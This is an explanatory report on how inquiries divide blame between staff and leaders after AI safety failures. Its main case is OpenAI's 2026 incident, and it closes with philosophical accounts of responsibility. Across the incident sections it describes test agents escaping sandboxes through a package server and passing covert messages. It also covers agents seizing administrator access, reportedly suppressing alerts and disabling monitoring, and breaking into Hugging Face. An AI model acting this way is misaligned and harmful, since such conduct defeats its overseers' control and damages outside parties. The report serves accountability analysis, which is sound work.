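# Accountability for Safety Failures at AI Developers: How Inquiries Divide Responsibility Between Staff and Leaders

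## What is an inquiry into an AI safety failure, and who carries it out?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies use safeguards such as software that keeps a model off the internet during testing, monitors that flag odd behaviour, and rules about who may approve a release. A safety failure is an event in which the safeguards failed, or nearly failed, to prevent harm or unauthorised action by a model. An inquiry is any organised attempt to establish how such a failure happened, whoever conducts it.

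An inquiry into an AI safety failure can be anything from two engineers spending an afternoon working out why an alarm didn't go off to an investigation by a committee of senators. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step approval) escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several kinds of inquiry followed within months. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law), and a group of state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) acting together. Alabama, California, Florida and Montana also have separate inquiries. OpenAI ran its own review and invited two outside research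 groups to examine part of the record.

### The chain of authority at a frontier developer

Every inquiry has to find out who could have decided differently, which depends on who has authority over what inside the company. OpenAI has published enough about how it assigns authority to serve as an example.

The chain starts with the on-call responder, an engineer or security analyst whose turn it is to answer alarms. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, alerts should go out within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The responder decides whether an alarm matters and whether to stop whatever set it off, which can be a serious decision for someone fairly junior. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that in June 2026, two weeks before the breach, on-call staff advised that a test run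 did not have to stop.

The research team works alongside the responder and runs the test or the training. The researchers choose the tasks and settings, and they usually know best what normal behaviour looks like, but they also want the results. Responders and researchers together are the front-line staff. The heads of security and the heads of safety rank above them. Security covers networks and credentials, and safety covers the conduct of the models. A warning reaches these heads only if someone escalates it, which means passing it to a person with the authority to act on it.

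The boundary between security and safety is a weak point. When an agent gets past a network control, the security department sees an intruder and the safety department sees a misbehaving model. OpenAI conceded after the breach that such conduct does "not always fit neatly" into the traditional categories. It promised a protocol with graded triggers for escalation and a clearer list of the teams that must take part. It also promised to clarify "decision rights", meaning who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. That promise gives an investigator good reason to ask the staff who were on duty in June who they believed had the authority to stop a run, though it does not prove that nobody had it.

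OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, sets out a more formal chain for the largest decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence on each covered system and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision on deployment, accepts whatever risk remains, and finds the staff and money for safeguards. The advisory group cannot block a decision by withholding its advice, because the leadership may decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board of directors oversees all of them. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. These details come from the April 2025 version. The framework was still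 the foundation of the company's approach in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on its legal obligations, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

This arrangement is useful to an inquiry because it makes a particular person responsible for accepting the risk. A safety leader who recommended a launch did not decide on it, and a chief executive who delegated the decision still chose the deputy who made it. However, the framework centres on deployment, so the people whose duties it describes may never review a test of a research prototype.

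The board committee has become more independent of OpenAI's executives, which matters to anyone investigating the company's leaders. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, its four leading members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was to advise on (OpenAI, 2024). *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how it became an independent oversight body that September, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with authority to delay a release. None of the four members named in the update was an OpenAI executive. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a requirement when they allowed OpenAI to restructure that directors consider only the company's mission in decisions on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that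 artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

### Kinds of inquiry

Inquiries differ chiefly in who commissions them, what the investigators can demand, and what comes out at the end.

| Kind | Who commissions it | What investigators can demand | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering post-mortem | The team or department that runs the system | Logs, and the cooperation of colleagues | A timeline, technical causes, a list of repairs |
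| Personnel investigation | Management, through human resources or company lawyers | Interviews with staff, company messages and devices | A decision about one person's conduct |
| Board or lawyer-led investigation | Directors, often through an outside law firm | Whatever the board can order managers to hand over, including their own messages | A confidential report, sometimes with a public summary |
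| Third-party review | The company, by invitation | Only what the company agrees to show | A report within an agreed scope |
| Regulator's or legislature's investigation | A public agency, an attorney general or a committee of legislators | Documents and testimony, under legal compulsion where the law provides it | Lawsuits, settlements, hearings, proposals for new law |
| Independent accident board | A standing public body with its own statute | Physical evidence, documents and testimony, under legal compulsion | A public account of causes, with recommendations and no penalties |

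Some inquiries do not fit neatly into one of the table's categories. After the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that it conducted its own review with external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, under the oversight of the board committee. This arrangement resembles a board investigation, but a committee that oversees management's review is in a weaker position than one that hires its own investigators, because managers still gather the evidence and write the first draft. The published report was closer to an engineering post-mortem, with a table of technical events, an explanation of which controls failed, and a repair plan. In it, OpenAI said that it had focused on technical lessons and that a separate review of its incident-response processes was continuing. The account of the weeks before the breach identifies staff by function ("on-call response staff", "leaders") and does not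 name them.

A personnel investigation has a much narrower scope, usually whether a particular employee broke a particular rule. OpenAI conducted one in the autumn of 2026 and dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was given the reasons only orally and without details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Outsiders can't check either account, which is common with personnel investigations because employers generally keep them private.

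Engineers are badly placed to investigate the executives who set their budgets, and a human resources department that reports to the chief executive is hardly better placed. A board investigation is meant to avoid this problem. Directors often hire a law firm to conduct it, partly for independence from management and partly because the results may fall under legal privilege, which is the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers, and work done for them, from disclosure.

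In a third-party review, the company invites the outside reviewers and sets their access. The two groups that examined OpenAI's records were METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had six days. Nguyen and colleagues point out that METR acknowledged its report did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Examining those subjects would probably have brought up managers' choices.

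Public investigators can open an inquiry without the company's consent, though they often begin by requesting information. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October 2026, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). At about the same time, California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, which is an order to provide answers, and a court can punish refusal. Regulators and attorneys general normally look for breaches of particular laws. Legislators can inquire more widely, since they may want to change the law or simply to question an executive in public.

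Nguyen and colleagues' list of inquiries does not include an independent accident board. The best-known such board is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. It can compel evidence, and it publishes what it considers the probable cause, along with recommendations. It cannot fine or dismiss anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages.

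Whoever commissions an inquiry also chooses its opening question, which tends to remain its focus. Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved will end up building the company's defence, because they will conclude that the behaviour was new and nobody could have foreseen it. They would start with management's decisions instead. This is sound advice about where to begin, but investigators still need to examine the model's behaviour. Whether managers should have foreseen an event depends partly on how similar models had behaved before, and only a technical investigation can establish that.

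### Cause, responsibility, blame, liability and accountability

Much of the argument over who was at fault comes from running five different ideas together.

An act or omission is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. Every failure has many causes in this sense. Some are standing conditions, such as understaffing or unclear authority, that made the failure more likely; these are organisational causes. People are responsible for a task when it is part of their job, whether or not anything goes wrong. They are blameworthy when they acted wrongly and could reasonably have acted otherwise, given what they knew or ought to have known. They are legally liable when a court or regulator can make them pay or otherwise penalise them, under tests set by law. They are accountable when they must explain the event to somebody entitled to ask, and must face the consequences.

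Suppose a developer tests a new model overnight. An engineer opens a network port, as her written instructions tell her to. The instructions are out of date, and the model reaches the internet through the port and wipes a dental clinic's records. The security lead was responsible for checking that the system was isolated before each test, but he had not done so. A week earlier, he had written to the research director that he had two people to do the work of five, and had asked her to postpone the test. She read the message and told him to skip the check because the launch date was fixed. The chief executive did not know about the test.

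The engineer's action let the model out, so she caused the damage, but she did nothing wrong. The security lead was responsible for the check. Most of the blame belongs to the research director, who knew of the danger and had the power to delay, but chose to keep the date. The clinic sues the company, which is liable because in most legal systems employers answer for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. The chief executive is accountable, so the board may ask him why two people were doing the work of five. He didn't know about the test, which may well clear him of blame for it, but he must still answer the board.

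Small changes to the story would shift the blame without changing the place of the engineer's action in the chain of causes. If she had seen a warning that the port was open to the internet and ignored it so she could go home, she would share the blame. If the security lead had never written his message, the case against the research director would depend on whether somebody in her post should have known about the shortage anyway. If the chief executive had set the launch date after reading the same message, he would be in much the same position as the research director.

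People often say something true about one of these things in a way that suggests another. "The engineer opened the port" describes a cause but sounds like blame. An executive who "takes full responsibility" is generally accepting accountability, which means little if there are no consequences. Nguyen and colleagues object to talk of "rogue" agents, which has the same problem. A model can be among the causes of a failure, but it holds no position, pays no damages, and cannot be made to give a board an explanation that would settle the matter. The remaining questions are therefore about people and the company.

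### Why the aims of an inquiry conflict

An inquiry into a failure may aim to learn how to prevent another, attribute responsibility, decide on sanctions, or inform the public. The people who commission inquiries often promise several of these at once, which is difficult because each aim requires something different from the same witnesses.

In one version of the story, the engineer saw a warning and closed it. Only she can report this, because no log records it and nobody else was there. It may be the most valuable fact in the case for the person who has to redesign the warning, because it shows that a trained engineer could see the message and carry on. But the person who decides on dismissals would treat it as a confession. If one interview serves both purposes, her safest answer is that she does not remember, and the warning stays unchanged.

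Staff may hold back in interviews if they think somebody could lose a job over one, even if nobody has. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the dismissed OpenAI researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the breach, wrote that their firing was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Wang argued that nobody can build advanced AI safely if "the people closest to the risks are afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The researchers are parties to the dispute, and silence is hard to measure, so their claim is weak evidence of how much colleagues now hold back. But whichever side is right about the dismissals, employees who cannot see the reasons for a firing have to guess at them, and cautious employees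 will assume that the person was fired for speaking up.

Sanctions get in the way of learning in other ways too. Someone who may lose a job or face prosecution deserves to know the allegation, reply to it and take advice, and a lawyer will often advise saying as little as possible. Fair punishment also requires fairly strong proof, whereas an engineer can close a network port the same afternoon on a reasonable suspicion. Once investigators have identified who was responsible, they tend to face less pressure to keep asking about staffing and deadlines. Publicity discourages witnesses who do not want their words printed in a newspaper, and publishing a full technical account may help the next attacker.

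There are still reasons to keep punishment. If inquiries never led to sanctions, reckless people would face no consequences. Senior decision-makers (the executives and directors who set goals, budgets, deadlines and acceptable risk) would probably benefit most, since a finding that "the organisation" failed need not have consequences for any individual. People harmed by the failure are also owed more than a list of repairs. A just culture, a policy of punishing recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest error, is one attempt to keep both learning and sanctions.

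Another approach is to give each aim to a different body. In American aviation, the accident board looks for causes and leaves penalties to regulators and courts. This separation is much harder to reproduce inside a company, because the same executives commission the post-mortem, employ the witnesses and approve the dismissals. Even if they promise to keep the interview notes from human resources, a regulator may subpoena them a year later.

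## What did OpenAI's 2026 inquiry find about people's decisions?

OpenAI published its inquiry's results on 26 August 2026 in a 37-page technical report and a shorter blog post. According to these documents, an internal team saw agents breaking their limits more than six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. On-call staff investigated an alarm two weeks before the breach, and the tests restarted four days before it. OpenAI did not say which department was in charge of several of the most important decisions.

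The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to break into a piece of software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers, and most had no internet access. But they could reach an internal server that had internet access, which ran a product called Artifactory and supplied them with software packages. Agents found that they could leave notes for one another on the server, and later that they could get online through it.

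### From the first sighting to the restart

The first note appeared on 12 May. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the package server. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that at about that time "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not say which team this was, or whether the team told anyone or considered stopping the work.

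The silence that followed probably did more harm than leaving a hole in the network open. OpenAI trained several new research models in May and June, including the one that later drove the breach. That model's agents could therefore use the message board and the unintended internet access while it trained. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. If someone had stopped the work in May, the model might have turned out differently.

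On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, a scan of a network for possible ways in. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

The on-call staff had some excuse. A port sweep is hardly surprising in a hacking test, and OpenAI apparently had no graded triggers for escalating such behaviour, since it promised in August to develop them. But the responders had found the agents communicating and moving through the network when they were supposed to work separately. More seriously, agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before, and the responders seem to have missed it. OpenAI reported finding evidence of this only in July.

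Advice normally goes to somebody else, who decides, so OpenAI's word "advised" leaves room for another decision-maker, perhaps the researchers running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarised the passage as saying that on-call staff determined the test need not stop, which may be right. An investigator would want to know who received the advice and what else that person knew.

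The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on 4 July, their traffic took the server down. An alert followed on 5 July, and staff restoring the service noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. This time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and add-on software that let agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' shared login and blocked the route agents had used to gain control. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board.

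Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, so the repairs held for at most a day of testing. OpenAI's table of events also lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on 6 July, before the tests resumed. It is unclear whether anyone noticed these attempts at the time or investigators found them in the logs weeks later.

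### The breach and the response

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

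OpenAI found out after another security alarm, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs that day, but an agent was still able to create a new administrator account more than four and a half hours after the alarm. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and on 21 July it disclosed its agents' involvement. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

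The alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. This may be a coincidence, but an investigator should ask who was on duty, how many tests they were covering, and whether they could reach anyone senior.

### What did the leaders know?

OpenAI's account of its leaders is one sentence in the technical report. OpenAI wrote that, at the time of the July repairs, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". On-call responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier.

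"Not apparent" could mean that nobody told the leaders, that somebody told them in a written record they did not open, or that they read about the message board and failed to see why it mattered. OpenAI did not say which of these happened. If nobody told them, the main questions are about the responders and the route for warnings, but if they read about it and did nothing, the main question is about their own judgement.

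The version of the sentence in OpenAI's blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is slightly narrower and covers only the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the 5 July incident. Neither version covers the research teams' managers or the heads of safety. The team that saw the message board in May presumably had a manager, but OpenAI did not say whether that manager knew.

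Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had been more direct on social media earlier in August. "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," he wrote, according to WIRED. His statement is useful because he was in a position to know, but he was describing his own department, and "we" can't include the responders who had found the message board in June. WIRED asked OpenAI why employees who knew about the board had apparently not told Stuckey and other executives. A spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded sooner, and said its continuing work would lead to further improvements. OpenAI has not publicly explained why the warnings went no further.

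Even if Stuckey's account is right, the restart may have been unreasonable. By 5 July responders knew that somebody or something had taken administrator control of an internal server. Their repairs cut back the agents' access, which suggests that they suspected the agents. But Stuckey also wrote that the "investigative thesis of that day" was very different from what the company knows now, so they may have had another explanation in mind. The incident record from 5 July would probably show what they believed. If they already believed that agents under test had seized the server, leaders could have seen that restarting within two days was risky without knowing about a message board.

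OpenAI's two documents, published the same day, also differ over how far the company fell short. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The blog post's wording concedes that OpenAI did not do what it ought to have done, while the report's wording concedes only that a faster response was possible, though OpenAI softened both statements with a reference to hindsight. The passage in the blog post is the closest OpenAI came to a finding about human conduct, but it treats the weakness as an organisational cause and leaves open whether front-line staff failed to pass the warnings on or managers had given them nobody to pass them to.

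Staff are almost absent from both documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained no reasoning by OpenAI employees and so was not the full report outsiders needed. The blog post quotes the agents' reasoning and messages many times, including what one agent wrote before it attacked Hugging Face. It quotes none from employees, so readers cannot see what the on-call responders wrote when they let the June test continue.

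### Decisions without an owner

OpenAI identified the on-call responders by their function, but it did not give even the functions of the people who set up the tests, decided how closely to watch them, and restarted them.

| Decision | What OpenAI disclosed | What it did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | Many research workloads used the same login to the package server, "by design" | Who approved the design, and whether anybody had objected |
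| Reduced safeguards | The tests ran without the protections that customers' versions have, to show what the models could really do | Who accepted the extra risk, and what was supposed to make up for it |
| Monitoring coverage | Software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble covered much of the company's internal coding, but not these tests | Who set the priorities, and whether cost or staffing influenced them |
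| Difficulty and length of the tests | Agents could work on each exercise for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow, though many exercises may have been impossible | Who set the limits, and who chose to keep the exercises that no model had solved |
| Restart on 7 July | The tests resumed after the repairs | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence |

The wording makes some of these decisions hard to see. The technical report states that "cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", without mentioning that people restarted them. In the blog post, OpenAI wrote that "we restarted" the evaluations, which acknowledges that people did it, but "we" could mean anyone from a researcher to the chief executive.

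OpenAI had a sensible reason for reducing the safeguards. If filters block a model from hacking, a test cannot show how well it hacks, and the company needs to know this before it decides what protections a released model requires. After the breach, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. This does not mean OpenAI should have used them in the tests, which would then have measured something else. But removing one layer of protection makes a company rely more heavily on the others, and the sandbox was the main one left. OpenAI wrote that the sandbox's controls "balanced security and utility" given the threat as it then understood it. An inquiry into people's decisions should find out who chose that balance and what they knew.

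In February, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards against misbehaviour that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra protections only when a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The dispute was about a released product and does not show who approved the tests in July. It does show that people at OpenAI regarded this combination as a reason for extra care five months before the breach. The agents in July reportedly worked independently for days.

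OpenAI said that the monitoring system it was running by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been in place during the incident. This is strong evidence that the gap in coverage mattered, but it overstates what the company could have expected in July if investigators had already tuned the system with knowledge of the breach. OpenAI said that it had used such knowledge to improve its monitors for its review of past runs, but did not make clear how much of that work went into the system in daily use. An extra alarm would also have helped only if somebody acted on it, and the test continued even though the alarm of 27 June worked.

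The choice of exercises is easier to overlook. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some exercises might be impossible, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that kept working on them for a long time were more likely to look for a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI drew the technical lesson that models should be trained to stop safely when a task is broken. The choice also raises a management question, because somebody gave very persistent agents a great deal of time on tasks that might have had no solution. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Those instructions might show whether anybody told the agents to stay within limits.

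### Was the company in too much of a hurry?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and offered an explanation for all of these decisions. He said the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also called it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also alleged that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on these allegations. Whether signs were ignored or missed would matter a great deal in judging any individual's responsibility, because only people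 who know about a warning can ignore it.

The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn have questioned its commitment to safety, and WIRED reported that the breach led OpenAI to re-examine its internal safety culture. This gives some support to Bonta's account of the culture, but much less to the claim that someone kept a particular test running to meet a deadline. That claim would need evidence about the people who made the decision.

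The known facts do not settle whether a launch deadline caused the hurry to restart the tests. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the breach, so a launch date for that model cannot explain the hurry. But it was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a commercial version. Such tests help determine what safeguards a product needs before release, so a delay in testing can delay a launch. Safety staff who wanted the results would have had their own reasons to restart quickly. OpenAI's account of the weeks before the breach does not discuss deadlines. The most useful evidence would be messages from 5 to 7 July that show who was waiting for the results and why.

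Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took misalignment (behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intended) seriously and had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it. WIRED noted comparable episodes involving models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. These episodes make it harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless, but they do not show that it didn't rush, because all of these companies are competing and may be under the same pressure.

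OpenAI's actions after the breach are a better answer than Pusateri's. It paused some of its training, held back its largest planned training run, and moved staff to security and safety work, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Its leaders were evidently willing to give up speed once the breach was public, but this doesn't show whether they would have done so in June if the on-call staff had asked.

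### New rules for stopping a test

The repair plan deals more directly with people than the account of the incident does. Under the plan, triggers for escalation will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by the end of June.

The most important change is that OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. A responder is called about these alerts at any hour and may end the experiment. Anyone who wants to continue must therefore show that continuing is safe, whereas in June the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The rule should also protect junior staff who pause an expensive test, since they are following company instructions.

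The alert process could still fail, because hacking tests are likely to set off many alarms, and people who are tired of interruptions or under pressure from researchers may be too quick to call an alert false. OpenAI plans to build tools that let responders halt every test of a given type at once, and software that ends a test if nobody answers the alert. These measures depend on the alert going out. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

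In May, people noticed the problem before any alarm led to an investigation. OpenAI said the new protocol would also cover what employees notice, but it gave far less detail about this than about automated alerts. It set no deadline for a researcher's report to reach someone who can act on it, and did not say what an employee should do if a manager ignores it.

### The unpublished review of process

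OpenAI's separate review of its response processes is the most likely source on who knew what in May and June, but the company does not appear to have published it by mid-November 2026. When Pusateri told the Associated Press what the company had done since the breach, he mentioned detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, but not a review of how staff and managers had handled the warnings.

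A separate review of the agents' activity is also continuing. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, a Vietnamese newspaper report from early October, said that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations of possible unusual activity, though a notice did not necessarily mean that agents had broken in. OpenAI expected the work to take months. The review should show much more about where the agents went, but it is not designed to explain why employees let them continue. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research won't explain this either, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which came after the sighting in May, the advice in June and the repairs of early July.

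## How should blame be divided between the person who acted and those who set the conditions?

Readers would disagree about how much blame each person deserves even if OpenAI published a full account of who saw the message board in May, who received the advice in June, and who restarted the tests in July. They would disagree because each person did only a small part of what went wrong, and most worked under conditions that somebody else had set.

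So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he preferred to ask what each person did and could have done. He rejected the easier options of holding the person at the top responsible for everything, or holding the whole organisation responsible but nobody in particular.

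The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of the problem. In a responsibility void, people's actions combine to produce an outcome that none of them is responsible for. In fragmented responsibility, some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. The breach of Hugging Face looks more like fragmentation. Whoever approved a shared login and whoever left the hacking tests unmonitored have different things to answer for, and neither was necessarily involved in the restart.

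### The nearest human

When responsibility is hard to trace, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the passengers. The nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged on the day of the accident. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief quickly suggested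 that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's original safety features, including automatic braking, did not work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was also partly responsible, because she had been looking down.

Elish's analysis of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is the closest parallel to an on-call responder's position. Under the rules for certifying autopilots, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be found to have failed. An AI developer could easily reason the same way about alarms. On 27 June the alarm worked and the responders let the test continue, so the responders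 look at fault, even if nobody had told them what to do about such an alarm.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer, not the technicians. By the time newspapers covered the accidents, months of inquiries had traced them to the software. The difference suggests that people should be most suspicious of accounts of individual error in the first days after an accident.

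### Knowledge, control and authority

A fairer approach is to let responsibility follow what people knew, what they could control and what they had the authority to decide. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, supplies most of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for a failure only if something they did, or neglected to do, contributed to it.
2. They are to blame only if they could have acted differently, and knew or should have known that they ought to.
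3. What people can do, and what they ought to find out, depends on their post. A responder can raise the alarm about one test. An executive can hire more responders, postpone the test or pay for a safer network.
4. Someone who sets conditions that make a certain kind of mistake likely contributes to that mistake when it happens.
5. So the blame each person deserves depends on what they knew or should have known, how much they could control, and what they had the authority to decide.

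The premise about conditions is the most controversial. An executive who sets a tight deadline can point out that nobody had to skip a safety check to meet it, and that the person who skipped it made a free choice. Thompson answers that some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. If a company rewards crews for finishing quickly, some crews will neglect safety. The executive who designed the rewards helped cause that neglect, even without choosing which crews would be at fault.

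Thompson also discusses a common excuse in large organisations, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true, since most employees are replaceable. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible for anything that several people were willing to do.

Under this argument, staff can still deserve more blame than their leaders. For example, a responder who hid an alarm from a conscientious manager would deserve most of the blame. Blaming one person more also does not require blaming another less. A manager who ignores a warning is no less at fault because the engineer who sent it had also been careless.

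### Can leaders be expected to know?

Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it was deliberate or negligent. He thinks an executive can be blamed without having foreseen the particular mistake, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. This standard addresses the objection that nobody running a company with thousands of employees can follow every test, and that blaming leaders for what they did not know is hindsight.

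Whether ignorance excuses someone depends largely on how specifically the kind of failure is described. If it is "a test goes wrong", ignorance would never be an excuse, because every executive should have foreseen that. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that "agents pass notes to each other in the names of folders on a package server", as OpenAI's agents did in July, so with a description that narrow, ignorance would always be an excuse. A fair description is specific enough to point to a precaution the person could have taken. "Agents that are good at breaking into computers may break into the computers around them" is a reasonable description, because it suggests isolating the tests and watching them closely.

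The objection protects a leader from blame for not personally knowing about the 27 June alarm. But it is a poor defence for a leader who left on-call staff without clear instructions about which alarms to pass on, because giving those instructions did not require knowing about that alarm.

### Do professionals have duties of their own?

Engineers and security analysts should bear some of the blame, even when their working conditions contributed to the failure. They have training that their managers often lack, and they can see things their managers can't. If leaders took all the blame, a careless analyst could always use the budget as an excuse.

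In *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978), the English judge Lord Denning ruled that some jobs demand so much skill, and small lapses in them are so dangerous, that a single failure is enough to justify dismissal. The psychologist James Reason called this a "hang them all" judgement in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). He objected that every pilot and control-room operator makes mistakes, so all of them would eventually lose their jobs under this principle.

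A milder version of the objection is correct, and Thompson accepts it. According to *Restoring Responsibility*, a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson puts most of the responsibility on those who design institutions but some on low-level officials. He judges those officials by what an average official could have accomplished in the circumstances. A responder without the authority to stop a test can still write to someone who has it and say clearly what is wrong. Failing to do even that is a fault, however badly the company is run.

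### Does shared blame deter anyone?

If an inquiry finds that fifty people each contributed a little, none of them has much reason to behave differently next time, a worry Thompson takes seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Collective Responsibility* describes a long dispute over whether people can blame groups for harm without eroding individual responsibility or treating innocent members unjustly. Thompson holds that, in practice, a court can fine a company whether or not the company is a moral agent, but individuals will still bear the consequences and have to make the repairs.

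Thompson's main example of an inquiry that avoided the question of individual responsibility is the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The commissioners wrote that they did not aim to assign individual blame. One co-chair later said that a list of bad actors would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility. This was probably a sensible political judgement, but Thompson argues that an analysis without individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers.

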